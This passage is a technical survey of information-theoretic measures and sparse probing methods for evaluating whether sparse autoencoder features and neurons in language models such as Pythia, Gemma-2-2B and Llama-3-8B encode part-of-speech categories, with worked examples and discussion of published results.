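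A common compromise is to divide mutual information by the average of the two entropies, which gives A a score of 0.36 and B a score of 0.25. Jerdee, Kirkley and Newman (2023), in *Normalized mutual information is a biased measure for classification and community detection*, argue against such symmetric versions because the score depends spuriously on the output under evaluation. In their tests of community-detection algorithms, the biases of the traditional measure changed which algorithm appeared best. The same problem arises here, since A and B hold almost the same amount of information about nouns, but B scores lower because it has higher entropy.

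When $Y$ covers all the tags at once, even the label-normalised score can be low for a feature that matches one tag perfectly. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) puts the entropy of the part-of-speech tags in an English UD treebank at 3.61 bits. A perfect noun feature in our text would supply 0.658 bits, or 18 per cent of that.

### Firing or strength, and the cost of more bins

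So far $X$ has had two values, but it can also record how strongly a feature fires. In *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2025) use activation strength to look for features that signal an answer unsupported by the documents given to the model. They sort each feature's activations into bins and rank the features by mutual information with the label. The binary version cannot contain more information about the label than the exact activation, since the activation determines whether the feature fired.

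Suppose the text has 100 words, and the feature again fires at strength 8 on 20 nouns and at strength 2 on 10 adjectives. Whether the feature fires provides 0.45 bits about nouns. With separate bins for the two strengths, it provides the full 0.72 bits, and no one has to choose a threshold. However, strength only helps if it differs between labels. Xiong and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis that it does not, in which case the strength of a single token's activation adds no information beyond whether the feature fired.

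Extra bins make the estimate less reliable. The simplest method, the plug-in estimate, treats the observed frequencies as the true probabilities. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, derives its bias from that of entropy. With $r$ categories and $N$ observations, the plug-in entropy is too low by about $(r-1)/2N$ in natural units. Mutual information equals $H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$, and the joint entropy has $rc$ categories if the label has $c$ values. Its larger error enters with a minus sign, so the result is too high:

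$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{-(r-1)-(c-1)+(rc-1)}{2N\ln 2} = \frac{(r-1)(c-1)}{2N\ln 2}\ \text{bits}$$

With $N = 10{,}000$, the bias is 0.00007 bits for a table with two rows and two columns, which is negligible beside the 0.009-bit difference between A and B. For 20 bins and 17 tags, it is 0.022 bits, almost as much information as feature C provides about nouns. Bâ recommends subtracting the bias, which does not increase the variance in large samples. This can change the ranking when features have different numbers of occupied bins, but not when every table has the same size.

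The correction removes only the average error, but a search for the highest-scoring feature tends to select one with a large upward error. Bâ connects the bias to the chi-square distribution that the scaled estimate follows when feature and label are unrelated. From this distribution, we estimate that the best of 130,000 unrelated binary features would score about 0.0014 bits on our text, some 20 times the average bias. That score is small for nouns but could matter for a tag whose entropy is only a few hundredths of a bit.

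The formula also assumes that each cell contains many words. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) applies the same correction to the states of small networks. When there were many samples per distinct state, the correction averaged 0.114 bits, less than the 0.148 bits by which estimates varied between training runs. If every word instead has its own state, the plug-in estimate equals the label's full entropy, even when the labels are random.

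### Adding up several features

It is tempting to add the values of several features to find out how much they provide together. Four identical copies of A would then provide 0.78 bits, more than the 0.658 bits there are to know. Once we know whether one copy fired, the others add nothing. The correct sum for two features is

$$I(X_1,X_2;Y) = I(X_1;Y) + I(X_2;Y \mid X_1)$$

where the last term is the information that the second feature adds for someone who already knows the first. (A researcher can also condition on word form, or on part of speech when the label is a dependency relation.)

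Adding the information from each feature can also underestimate the total. Suppose one feature fires only on the 850 singular nouns and another only on the 850 plural nouns. Each provides 0.250 bits, for a sum of 0.499, but together they identify every noun and provide 0.658 bits. Each feature provides more information when we know the other, because the other identifies the nouns it misses.

Both situations are plausible in a large dictionary, and Bondielli and colleagues found that several features contribute to each part of speech. Xiong and colleagues select the set of features with the largest sum of individual values, which is the same as taking the top-ranked features and could fill the set with near-duplicates. This is one of several rules for choosing which features a k-sparse probe may use.

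### Can a dictionary contain more information than the activation?

An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain more information about a label than the activation does. This is the data-processing inequality. For any function $g$ of a representation $R$,

$$I(Y;R) \ge I(Y;g(R))$$

The small dictionary from the first section has features pointing right, up, left and down. With ReLU, its code loses no information, because the decoder can rebuild any activation exactly, so the two sides are equal. TopK with $k = 1$ gives (2, 1) and (2, 0.5) the same code, so it loses information about any label that differs between them.

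A code can make information easier to use without adding any. Suppose that a word is a noun whenever the second coordinate is above 1 or below −1, that this coordinate's values are spread symmetrically around zero, and that the first coordinate is irrelevant. A linear probe on the activation fails to tell nouns from other words, because nouns lie on both sides of zero. The ReLU code carries the same total information, but a linear probe on it can identify every noun by adding "up" and "down" and checking whether the sum exceeds 1.

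Pimentel and colleagues turned this distinction into an objection to much of the work on probes. They argue that if probing is meant to measure how much information a representation contains about a label, the natural quantity is mutual information. Nobody can compute it from bins for a whole activation vector, since practically every word in context has a unique vector. A probe provides a lower bound instead:

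$$I(Y;R) \ge H(Y) - H_q(Y \mid R)$$

Here $H_q(Y \mid R)$ is the probe's average log loss. The bound gets tighter as the probe's predictions improve, so one should use the best probe available, however complex. This contradicts the usual preference for simple probes.

They then argue that if every sentence produces unique vectors, one could in principle recover the sentence from them. The vectors of BERT, the language model they studied, would therefore contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself, so with a perfect probe we would learn about the language rather than the model.

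Their experiments show how far real probes are from this ideal. For each of 11 languages, they compared multilingual BERT with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context. On Turkish part-of-speech tags, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. In theory BERT cannot do worse, since its vectors determine the word. The paper attributes such results to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set. Its estimates therefore reflect both how much information is present and how easily a probe can extract it. The paper calls for a more rigorous definition of ease of extraction.

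Two candidates had appeared shortly before. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, restrict the reader to a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted predictors, such as linear probes:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Each term is the lowest average log loss that any member of the family can achieve, first without $X$ and then with it. If the family includes every possible predictor, the result is ordinary mutual information. Xu and colleagues' main example is an encrypted message, which contains everything the plain text does but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decryption creates usable information, and in our example the SAE does the same for a linear probe. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality. *Data Checklist*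 (2024) agrees on the substance but describes processing as making existing information more usable, without violating the inequality.

The other candidate is minimum description length. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the representations, including the bits needed to communicate the probe. In the online version, the sender transmits a small first block of labels without a model. Both parties then train the same probe on that block, the sender uses it to encode the next block, and they repeat the process with more data each time. A label that the probe can learn from few examples needs a short code.

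They tested this on Penn Treebank tags with ELMo, an older language model, and compared the real tags with a control task that gives each word type a random tag. In the model's first layer above the word representations, the probe's accuracy was 97.5 per cent on the real tags and 91.9 per cent on the random ones. The code length was 96 kilobits for the real tags and 515 kilobits for the random ones. The random tags took more than five times as many bits, although accuracy differed by only 5.6 percentage points, which is good evidence that code length reflects effort that accuracy misses.

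Neither proposal gives a number that belongs to the representation alone. Usable information depends on the family of predictors, and description length depends on the probe and how it learns. This is less of a drawback for sparse features, because restricting the predictor is part of the question. If Pimentel and colleagues are right, the claim that a whole dictionary contains information about nouns is almost trivial, but the claim that a single feature, read only as firing or not, removes 30 per cent of the uncertainty is substantive. Nobody could reconstruct the sentence from that one bit. An exact activation value might be nearly unique to its context, so the triviality objection could also apply to a single feature unless its activations are grouped into coarse bins.

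### Separability as mutual information

Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, score features by how differently they activate on different classes. Two classes may both activate a feature but at clearly different strengths, and a count of shared features would miss this. For $k$ classes, let $f_i$ be the distribution of a feature's activation on class $i$, and let $M$ be the plain average of these distributions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is

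$$\text{JSD} = H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}H(f_i)$$

This is the mutual information between an activation and its class. Let $C$ be a class chosen at random, with each equally likely, and let $X$ be an activation drawn from that class. The overall distribution of $X$ is $M$, so the first term is $H(X)$. The second term is $H(X \mid C)$, the average entropy of $X$ once the class is known. Their difference is $I(X;C)$. The concept separability score divides this difference by $\log_2 k$, the entropy of $k$ equally likely classes, and takes the square root. The score for a layer is the average over its features.

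If nouns and other words each count for half, the mutual information is 0.26 bits for A and 0.38 for B. This weighting widens B's narrow lead because B's high recall on nouns counts for more and its false positives count for less. Taking the square root then raises the scores to 0.51 and 0.62.

On a part-of-speech dataset with four classes, the average score was 0.343 for the original activations of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. It was 0.539 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.600 for one with about 65,000. At each size, a less sparse SAE scored lower (0.425 and 0.549, respectively). For a version of DeepSeek-R1, the score rose from 0.367 to 0.597 with an SAE.

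Fereidouni and colleagues assign a score of 1 to any feature whose activations all come from a single class, which complicates the comparison between SAEs and the original activations. It is unclear from their description whether zeros count as activations. If a feature fires on 1 per cent of nouns and never on the other three classes, the formula gives it 0.05 when zeros count, but the rule gives it 1 when they don't. Excluding zeros would favour SAEs, which have many rarely active features, over the original activations, which are almost never zero. It would also leave few activations from which to estimate four distributions for each rare feature, so the upward bias would favour SAEs as well.

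Separability also predicts how selectively a class can be removed. Fereidouni and colleagues suppressed the activations relevant to one class at a time and measured how much more accuracy fell on that class than on the others. The correlation between separability and this difference was 0.77 for methods that suppress activations selectively and 0.66 for setting whole features to zero. These correlations pool SAEs with the original activations, so they may partly reflect other differences between the two.

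## How many features does it take to predict a label?

A model may encode a label across several features that identify it only in combination, and scores for single features would miss this. A k-sparse probe, a simple classifier that may use at most $k$ features, tests for it. Researchers train the probe at several values of $k$ to see how quickly its predictions improve with $k$. If one feature predicts the label as well as fifty do, the label has something close to a dedicated feature. Gurnee and colleagues developed the method on neurons, and other researchers later applied it to SAE features.

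### The procedure

For one label and one value of $k$, the steps are:

1. Divide the annotated words into a training part and a test part.
2. On the training part, score every feature for how closely it is related to the label.
3. Keep the $k$ features with the highest scores.
4. Fit a logistic regression to those $k$ features alone.
5. Compute precision, recall and F1 on the test part.

The researcher then repeats this for other values of $k$. If $S$ is the set of features kept, the logistic regression estimates the probability that a word has the label as

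$$p(y=1 \mid f) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-w_0-\sum_{j\in S} w_j f_j\right)}$$

and predicts the label when this exceeds one half. Training sets the weights $w_j$ and the offset $w_0$.

With $k=1$, this is close to the search for the best single feature, except that training chooses the firing threshold. The weight can also be negative, so a feature that fires on everything except nouns would make an excellent noun probe.

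A probe's F1 also depends on how the two classes are weighted. Feature B from the earlier example fires on 4,000 words, of which 40 per cent are nouns. An ordinary logistic regression on whether B fires would estimate the probability of a noun at 0.40 when B fires, so it would never predict a noun and its F1 would be zero. Gurnee and colleagues trained all their probes with balanced class weights, which give the two classes equal total weight. In our text, each noun would then count 4.9 times as much as each non-noun. The estimated probability would rise to 0.77, and the probe would predict a noun whenever B fires, giving an F1 of 0.57, as before.

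### Choosing the features

Trying every possible set of features is rarely feasible, because a dictionary of 131,072 features contains about 375 trillion sets of three. Most researchers therefore rank the features and take the top $k$, and Gurnee and colleagues compared several ways of doing so.

The simplest rule takes the difference between a feature's average activation on the words with the label, $P$, and on the words without it, $N$:

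$$s_j = \bar{x}_j(P) - \bar{x}_j(N)$$

where $\bar{x}_j$ is the average activation of feature $j$ over the given set of words. (Their main text takes the absolute value of this difference, but the formula in their appendix does not. Without it, a feature that fires on everything except the label would rank last.) The rule favours features with large activations. Suppose one feature fires at strength 1 on every noun and nowhere else, while another fires at strength 20 on 30 per cent of nouns and 10 per cent of other words. The perfect feature has a difference of 1 and the poor one a difference of 4. The F-statistic avoids this by dividing the variation between the two classes by the variation within them. Mutual information is also insensitive to scale in principle, and Gurnee and colleagues estimated it from the distances between neighbouring activations, without bins.

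These rules score each feature separately, but other methods account for what the rest of the features already provide. One method trains a probe on all the features with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, and then ranks the features by the size of their weights. Adaptive thresholding trains a probe on many features, keeps those with the largest weights, and retrains on the smaller set, repeating until $k=1$. Retraining should help when near-duplicate features split a weight between them, because if one is dropped, the other can take over its share. Optimal sparse probing searches directly for the best set of $k$ features, using an algorithm that can prove that no other set of that size achieves a lower training loss.

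An invented example shows why the best single features need not form the best set. Suppose our 10,000 words form 500 sentences and include 600 proper nouns, and that capital letters occur only on proper nouns and at the start of sentences. Three features fire as follows:

| Feature fires on | Proper nouns | Other words | F1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalised words | 600 | 480 | 0.71 |
| Names of people | 360 | 0 | 0.75 |
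| First words of sentences | 20 | 480 | 0.04 |

The first-word feature is almost useless alone. It provides 0.0003 bits of information about proper nouns, and F1, mutual information and the difference of means all rank it last. With $k=2$, ranking by any of these measures would keep the features for capitals and people. The people feature adds nothing to recall, since every name it fires on is capitalised, and a probe with balanced weights would predict a proper noun for every capitalised word. The probe's F1 would be 0.71, lower than that of the people feature alone. The features for capitals and first words together reach an F1 of 0.98, because the probe can give the first-word feature a negative weight to discount capitals at the start of a sentence. It then misses only the 20 proper nouns that start a sentence.

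A method that considers features jointly can find this pair, but only if earlier filtering hasn't removed either feature. Gurnee and colleagues first kept only the 1,024 neurons in each layer with the largest difference of means. For optimal sparse probing they kept only 50, so the proof of optimality applies only to sets drawn from those 50. The first-word feature has a difference of means close to zero, so a filter like this would probably remove it before the search began.

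*On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021) warns against a related mistake, which Gurnee and colleagues describe as conflating the quality of a ranking with the quality of a classifier. A high F1 shows that the probe can predict the label from the features it received, but not that the features most closely tied to the label were ranked highest. One way to check the ranking is to train the same probe on randomly chosen features and compare the F1 scores.

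In *Probing for Constituency Structure in Neural Language Models*, Arps, Samih and colleagues (2022) trained probes on RoBERTa, an older language model, to predict whether a word begins, continues or ends a phrase in the Penn Treebank, or forms one by itself. A probe trained on 20 to 30 per cent of the neurons matched the accuracy of one trained on all of them, but it made little difference whether those neurons were ranked highest, ranked lowest or chosen at random. The ranking is therefore weak evidence of where the model represents phrases. This may be because their "neurons" are coordinates of whole layer outputs, which have no privileged basis, so any large subset of them is likely to contain much the same information.

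### Results on neurons

Gurnee and colleagues probed seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They looked at neurons in the multi-layer perceptrons, where a single coordinate is more likely to be meaningful. Their grammatical data, probably from the English Web Treebank, have 281,044 tokens labelled for 16 parts of speech (all the UD tags except PART, for particles), 29 dependency relations and 22 morphological properties, such as past tense and plural number. Each label became a separate yes-or-no task, and about 20 per cent of the examples in these tasks were positive.

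For all but the most common labels, that share makes the scores higher than they would be on running text. A probe with a recall of 0.9 that also fires on 5 per cent of words without the label has an F1 of 0.86 when 20 per cent of words have the label, but only 0.26 when 1 per cent do.

To compare selection rules, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes with one to eight neurons. They took the best layer for each combination of model and label and averaged the F1 scores over all their tasks, which number more than 100 and also cover programming languages, compound words and facts about people:

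| Selection rule | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=4$ | $k=8$ | Run time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.690 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.874 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.869 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-regularised probe | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.882 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

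Apart from random choice, the rules differ by at most two percentage points, and the one that needs the least compute is among the best at $k=1$. The L1 probe and optimal sparse probing score highest at $k=4$ and $k=8$. We would expect this pattern if overlap between features is the main weakness of scoring them separately, since a single feature has nothing to overlap with. Gurnee and colleagues suggest using a fast rule to find promising neurons and layers, then an optimal method to refine and verify the result.

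Eight random neurons reach 0.755, about nine tenths of the best score at $k=1$. If the filter also applied to this baseline, as the description of the procedure implies, the random neurons came from the 1,024 with the largest difference of means. Those 1,024 make up half of each layer in the smallest model but only one sixteenth in the largest. Neurons drawn at random from the whole layer might therefore have scored lower.

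For the main experiment, Gurnee and colleagues used adaptive thresholding to reduce $k$ from 256 to 1. They expected scale to matter, and larger models did need fewer neurons for programming languages and facts about people. But for parts of speech, the relation between $k$ and F1 changed surprisingly little from the smallest model to the largest. Their explanation is that even small models learn such common and useful categories, while rarer ones appear only in larger models. Larger models may also replace one broad neuron with several specific ones. For instance, a neuron for words in capitals could split into separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in code and shouting, so a probe for capitals would need more neurons.

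These curves show the highest test score across all of a model's layers, which biases the scores slightly upward. The bias may be greater for the larger models, which have up to 32 layers, compared with six in the smallest.

Some labels can be predicted from the full activation but not reliably from a few neurons. For particular prefixes and suffixes, sparse probes did poorly even though a dense probe, which reads the whole activation, was fairly accurate. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't need dedicated neurons for these affixes because the token's own embedding already contains the information.

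Many neurons may respond to a label even when $k$ is small, because adding a neuron that duplicates one already in a sparse probe does not improve its predictions. For compound words in the early layers of Pythia 1B, between one and five neurons usually had a clearly higher F1 than the rest, but the top 50 all scored well. Gurnee and colleagues recommend removing the selected neurons and repeating the search to find the others. The value of $k$ at which performance levels off is the number of features a linear probe needs to predict the label, which may be far smaller than the number that respond to it.

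### Moving the method to SAE features

The same procedure works on an SAE with feature activations in place of neuron activations. According to Chanin and colleagues, Gao and colleagues adapted it to evaluate SAEs. Many human concepts should each have a single feature in a good SAE, so researchers usually focus on $k=1$.

We should expect random SAE features to score far worse than random neurons, which makes a large margin over chance easier to achieve with SAE features. One of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues trained has 32,768 features, of which 40 are active on an average token. A feature chosen at random is therefore active on about 0.12 per cent of tokens on average, and even eight such features would all be inactive on about 99 per cent of tokens.

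*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for comparing SAEs, includes sparse probing among its eight evaluations. A March 2025 update covered seven SAE designs trained on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, each with three dictionary sizes from about 4,000 to 65,000 features and six levels of sparsity. The Matryoshka design ranked near the top on sparse probing when between 20 and 200 features were active per token. Its advantages across the benchmark were clearest in the largest dictionaries and could disappear in smaller ones. Several other designs aimed mainly at improving reconstruction often performed similarly, so lower reconstruction error does not guarantee features that match human labels better.

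A Matryoshka SAE trains nested dictionaries. For example, the first 128 features must reconstruct the activation on their own, as must the first 512, and so on up to the full dictionary. This encourages general concepts to appear in the smallest level. It also discourages absorption, because a gap in a general feature would worsen the reconstruction at that level. However, the smallest level behaves like a very small SAE, so it is more prone to hedging.

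Parts of speech are a good test of this trade-off because they are general categories that should appear in the smallest levels. SAEBench's classification datasets do not cover them, so Chanin and colleagues built their own test from the Penn Treebank. For each of seven tags, they looked for the single SAE feature that best separated words with that tag from other words. The tags are TO (the word *to*), IN, DT, CC (coordinating conjunctions), NNS, PRP (personal pronouns) and POS (the possessive ending).

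They trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B with five nested levels, and varied how much the smaller levels counted in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m}\beta_m\,\mathcal{L}_m + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_m$ is the reconstruction loss plus the sparsity penalty for the first $m$ features alone, and $\beta_m$ is the weight of that level. The full dictionary has a weight of 1, and each smaller level's weight is that of the next larger level times a fixed multiplier. A multiplier of 0 gives a standard SAE, and 1 gives a standard Matryoshka SAE. With a multiplier of 0.75, the weights from the smallest level to the largest are 0.32, 0.42, 0.56, 0.75 and 1.

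Chanin and colleagues report that a multiplier of about 0.75 did better on sparse probing than either the standard SAE or the standard Matryoshka SAE. They trained ten SAEs at each setting, so a lucky training run is an unlikely explanation. They make this claim without distinguishing the part-of-speech test from the SAEBench datasets, and they plot the part-of-speech scores without giving numerical values. The result supports their view that absorption and hedging both reduce agreement with general labels, but it does not show how much of the shortfall each causes for a given tag.

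One multiplier may also not suit every tag. In a small simulation with one general feature and three specific ones, a single weight could balance the two problems almost perfectly when the specific features were equally common. When the specific features fired on 2, 20 and 50 per cent of the general feature's occurrences, no single weight worked for all three. Words within a part of speech differ in frequency at least as much.

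The choice of tags also makes the test easier than one on all parts of speech. TO covers one word, and most of the other tags cover short lists of words. A feature for the token *to* could score almost perfectly at $k=1$ without representing anything grammatical, whereas no feature for a single word could do the same for nouns or verbs.

### Split, compositional or spread?

Gurnee and colleagues point out that a sharp rise in F1 between $k=1$ and $k=5$ has several possible explanations, so it does not by itself show that the model spreads the label over five features. The label may be split into subtypes, as when a model has separate neurons for footballers and baseball players but none for athletes. It may be compositional, as when "living female footballer" requires one neuron for living people, one for women and one for football. Or it may be spread over neurons that each respond to a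 mixture of unrelated things.

The last arrangement appeared in Pythia 1B, where three neurons in one layer all fired on "social security". Each also fired on many unrelated phrases, sometimes more strongly, but the sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens observed. The sum works because each neuron fires on different unrelated phrases, so few of those phrases activate all three.

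The following invented features produce similar curves for different reasons, using our text with 850 singular and 850 plural nouns:

| | Split | Compositional | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | noun | plural noun | plural noun |
| One feature fires on | singular nouns | all nouns | plural nouns and 850 unrelated words |
| The other fires on | plural nouns | plural nouns and 250 other plural words | plural nouns and 850 different unrelated words |
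| Best F1 with one feature | 0.67 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| F1 with both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelled words on which both fire | 0 | 850 | 850 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0 | 0.44 | 0.33 |

Jaccard similarity is the number of words on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one does. A value of zero identifies the split label, whose features never fire together. Jaccard similarity cannot distinguish the compositional label from the spread one, as Gurnee and colleagues also warn, because in both cases the features fire together on every labelled word. Telling them apart requires examining the words on which each feature fires alone. If those words share a property, such as being plural, the label is probably compositional.

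Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom studied which features fire together in SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. They counted how often each pair of features fired on the same token, converted the counts to Jaccard similarities, and removed weak links until the features fell into groups of at most 200. Some pairs fired together more often than if they were independent, but this was less common in larger dictionaries. A label that seems to need a combination of features in a small SAE may therefore have its own feature in a larger one.

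Several of their groups had a hub, a feature that fired along with each of the others. In GPT-2 Small, one group contained features for the citizens of different countries, and its hub appeared to mark the difference between words such as *German* and *Germans*, so grammatical number seems to combine with the identity of the word. A hub can be hard to recognise on its own. In a similar group for days of the week, the hub looked like another feature for *Tuesday*, but in combination with the others it indicated that the token had no leading space.

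When a label is split across several features, those features can overlap. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, Clarke and colleagues found that the possessive ending has separate features for possessors that are named people or groups, people in a general role (such as *plaintiffs*), and things. Between clear examples of two types, one feature gradually weakened as the other strengthened, and both fired on intermediate cases. They found similar overlap for uses of *how*, where a fragment such as "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, activated several features. They suggest that such overlap reflects ambiguity in the text.

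The possessive ending is also one of the seven tags in the test by Chanin and colleagues, who used the same layer of the same model with different SAEs. If their SAEs divide possessives in the same way and have no general feature for them, a $k=1$ probe would detect only one type and have low recall. A low score would then mean that the features are more specific than the tag, not that the SAEs fail to represent possessives.

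Clarke and colleagues searched for groups that they could interpret, so these examples show what can happen but don't establish how often. Jaccard similarity can also miss cases where one feature fires only when another does. If a specific feature fires on 20 nouns and a general one fires on all 1,700, their similarity is only 0.01. Computing the share of each feature's firings on which the other also fires would detect this relation.

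The benchmark SAEBench tests for splits automatically. It adds features to a sparse probe one at a time and counts a new feature as part of a split if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. Karvonen and colleagues apply this rule to probes that predict a word's first letter. The rule could mislead for parts of speech, because a feature can raise F1 without being part of a split. In the proper-noun example, adding the first-word feature to the capitals feature raises F1 from 0.71 to 0.98, although first words are not a kind of proper noun. Even with random neurons, the average in the table above rises by 0.056 when a second neuron is added.

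A label can also appear split because of absorption, where a general feature fails to fire on some words and many specific features fire on them instead. SAEBench looks for this in words that the selected features miss but a probe on the full activation classifies correctly. It then checks whether another feature fires on those words and contributes at least 40 per cent of the activation's projection onto the probe's direction. The feature's direction must also have a cosine similarity of at least 0.025 with the probe's. This requirement is weak because the similarity between random directions in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B has a standard deviation of about 0.021, so the test depends mainly on the 40 per cent rule.

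## Does each part of speech have its own feature?

In Llama-3-8B, Bondielli and colleagues found a group of features for each of the 17 UD tags, rather than a single dictionary feature that fires on nearly all the words with that tag and on few others. By their measure, the groups range from about 4 features for coordinating conjunctions to about 80 for adjectives, and a typical word activates the groups of two or three other tags as well as its own.

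### From a probe to a group of features

The study uses activations from layer 30, near the end of the model, and an SAE trained by EleutherAI with 131,072 features. For each tag, the researchers trained a logistic regression probe to separate words with that tag from all other words in GUM's training split. Even with an L1 penalty, the noun probe had 10,043 features with non-zero weights, and the probe for coordinating conjunctions had 645.

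To estimate how many of these features a tag needs, they ranked the features with positive weights from largest to smallest. They then measured coverage, the share of a tag's words on which at least one of the top $k$ features fires:

$$C_c(k)=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{w}\max_{j\le k} z_j(w)$$

The sum runs over the $N_c$ words with tag $c$, and $z_j(w)$ is 1 if the feature ranked $j$ fires on word $w$ and 0 otherwise. The maximum is therefore 1 whenever any of the top $k$ features fires on $w$. The group for a tag is its top $k$ features, where $k$ is the smallest value for which coverage reaches 0.95.

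Suppose a text has 100 coordinating conjunctions, of which 75 are *and*, 12 are *but*, 9 are *or*, and 4 are other words. If the top three features fire on *and*, *but* and *or* respectively, coverage rises from 0.75 to 0.87 and then to 0.96, so the group has three features.

The paper's appendix gives the number of features with non-zero weight for each tag, and the percentage of them that belong to the group. Multiplying the two gives the group sizes:

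| Tag | Features with non-zero weight | Percentage in the group | Features in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOUN | 10,043 | 0.34 | 34 |
| VERB | 7,404 | 0.70 | 52 |
| ADJ | 8,877 | 0.91 | 81 |
| PROPN | 5,252 | 1.14 | 60 |
| ADV | 5,218 | 1.38 | 72 |
| INTJ | 1,010 | 3.76 | 38 |
| PRON | 2,623 | 0.76 | 20 |
| CCONJ | 645 | 0.62 | 4 |
| DET | 2,647 | 0.42 | 11 |
| AUX | 2,651 | 1.06 | 28 |
| ADP | 6,511 | 0.25 | 16 |
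| NUM | 1,001 | 1.20 | 12 |
| PART | 1,694 | 0.47 | 8 |
| SCONJ | 3,762 | 0.45 | 17 |
| PUNCT | 2,129 | 0.33 | 7 |
| SYM | 460 | 5.65 | 26 |
| X | 916 | 8.95 | 82 |

These sizes add up to 568, but the groups contain only 498 different features, because about 60 of them (12 per cent) belong to more than one group. Those 60 account for the 70 extra memberships, so at least 50 of them belong to exactly two groups. A classifier that uses only these 498 features assigns tags almost as accurately as one that uses the whole dictionary. The 95 per cent threshold isn't critical to this result, since a lower threshold that kept about a third as many features reduced accuracy by only about 5 percentage points.

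Some probes depend heavily on one feature. In the determiner probe, feature 75751 has a weight of about 5.5, so each extra unit of its activation multiplies the odds of a determiner by about 245. The probes for punctuation (5.5), coordinating conjunctions (4.3), pronouns (2.7) and verbs (2.2) also each have one dominant feature. No feature stands out for adjectives, adverbs or proper nouns, whose largest weights are between 0.7 and 0.8. Even the dominant features are not enough on their own. The determiner feature must miss more than 5 per cent of determiners, because the group needed ten more features.

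A few features are also among the ten with the largest weights for three different tags, and Bondielli and colleagues suggest that these features may have several functions. One of them, feature 116300, is in the top ten for coordinating conjunctions, numerals and pronouns. Words of all three types can open an English sentence, so it may simply be a first-token feature of the kind described earlier.

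### Small groups and small vocabularies

The groups for closed classes, which have a limited stock of words, are mostly smaller than those for open classes such as nouns and verbs. Bondielli and colleagues attribute this mainly to the number of forms in each category. A category with a handful of fixed forms needs only a handful of features, one for each form, as in the example with *and*, *but* and *or*. They therefore advise against taking the smaller groups as evidence that the SAE isolates determiners and conjunctions as grammatical categories and does less well with adjectives. The results from their controlled sentences are consistent with this explanation. When the determiner is always *the*, the share of the determiner group that fires takes a single value, and it varies only when the sentences also include *a*, *an* and bare plurals.

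If this is right, the noun group may be better evidence of abstraction than the much smaller conjunction group. Assuming the paper's tag counts are for the training split, 34 features cover at least 95 per cent of 29,289 nouns, an average of more than 800 each. Few single nouns, if any, would occur that often in a corpus of this size, so most of the coverage must come from features that fire on many different nouns. But coverage does not show whether those features are specific to nouns.

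By contrast, the 82 features for the miscellaneous tag X cover about 315 training words, fewer than four each. They look like a list of individual cases, which would help explain the group's low coverage on the test split. The group is probably this large more because examples are scarce than because the category is broad.

Vocabulary cannot explain all the differences in size, because the sizes change between layers. The researchers repeated the analysis at layers 2 and 15, using the SAE trained for each layer:

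| Features in the group | Layer 2 | Layer 15 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 71 | 35 | 16 |
| SCONJ | 7 | 51 | 17 |
| NOUN | 12 | 38 | 34 |
| PROPN | 22 | 47 | 60 |
| All groups, without duplicates | 530 | 501 | 498 |

The preposition group shrinks from 71 features to 16 across the layers, even though English has the same prepositions at every layer. At layer 2 it is about six times the size of the noun group, whereas closed classes usually have smaller groups than open ones. Bondielli and colleagues conclude that their findings hold across the model, with some redistribution among tags. The totals support this conclusion, but a claim that closed classes have small groups would need to specify the layer.

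Ranking features by weight may also make groups larger than necessary. A logistic regression multiplies each weight by an activation, so a feature with large activations can have a strong effect even if its weight is small. Suppose one feature fires at strength 20 on every noun and has a weight of 0.25, while another fires at strength 1 on a few nouns and has a weight of 1. The first adds 5 to the noun score and the second adds only 1, but the second ranks higher. A good noun feature could therefore rank below several poor ones, and the group would include them all. The published results do not give the best single-feature F1 for each tag, which would test more directly whether a tag has its own feature.

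### How often do the groups fire on the wrong words?

Coverage counts only hits, so Bondielli and colleagues also tested how often a group fires on words with other tags. Their controlled dataset has 160 nouns, half of them animate, and 20 verbs, half of them irregular, all in simple sentences. They counted a tag as predicted whenever any feature in its group fired. Average recall was 0.937, but precision was only 0.192. Dividing recall by precision gives about 4.9 predicted tags per word, of which about 3.9 are wrong.

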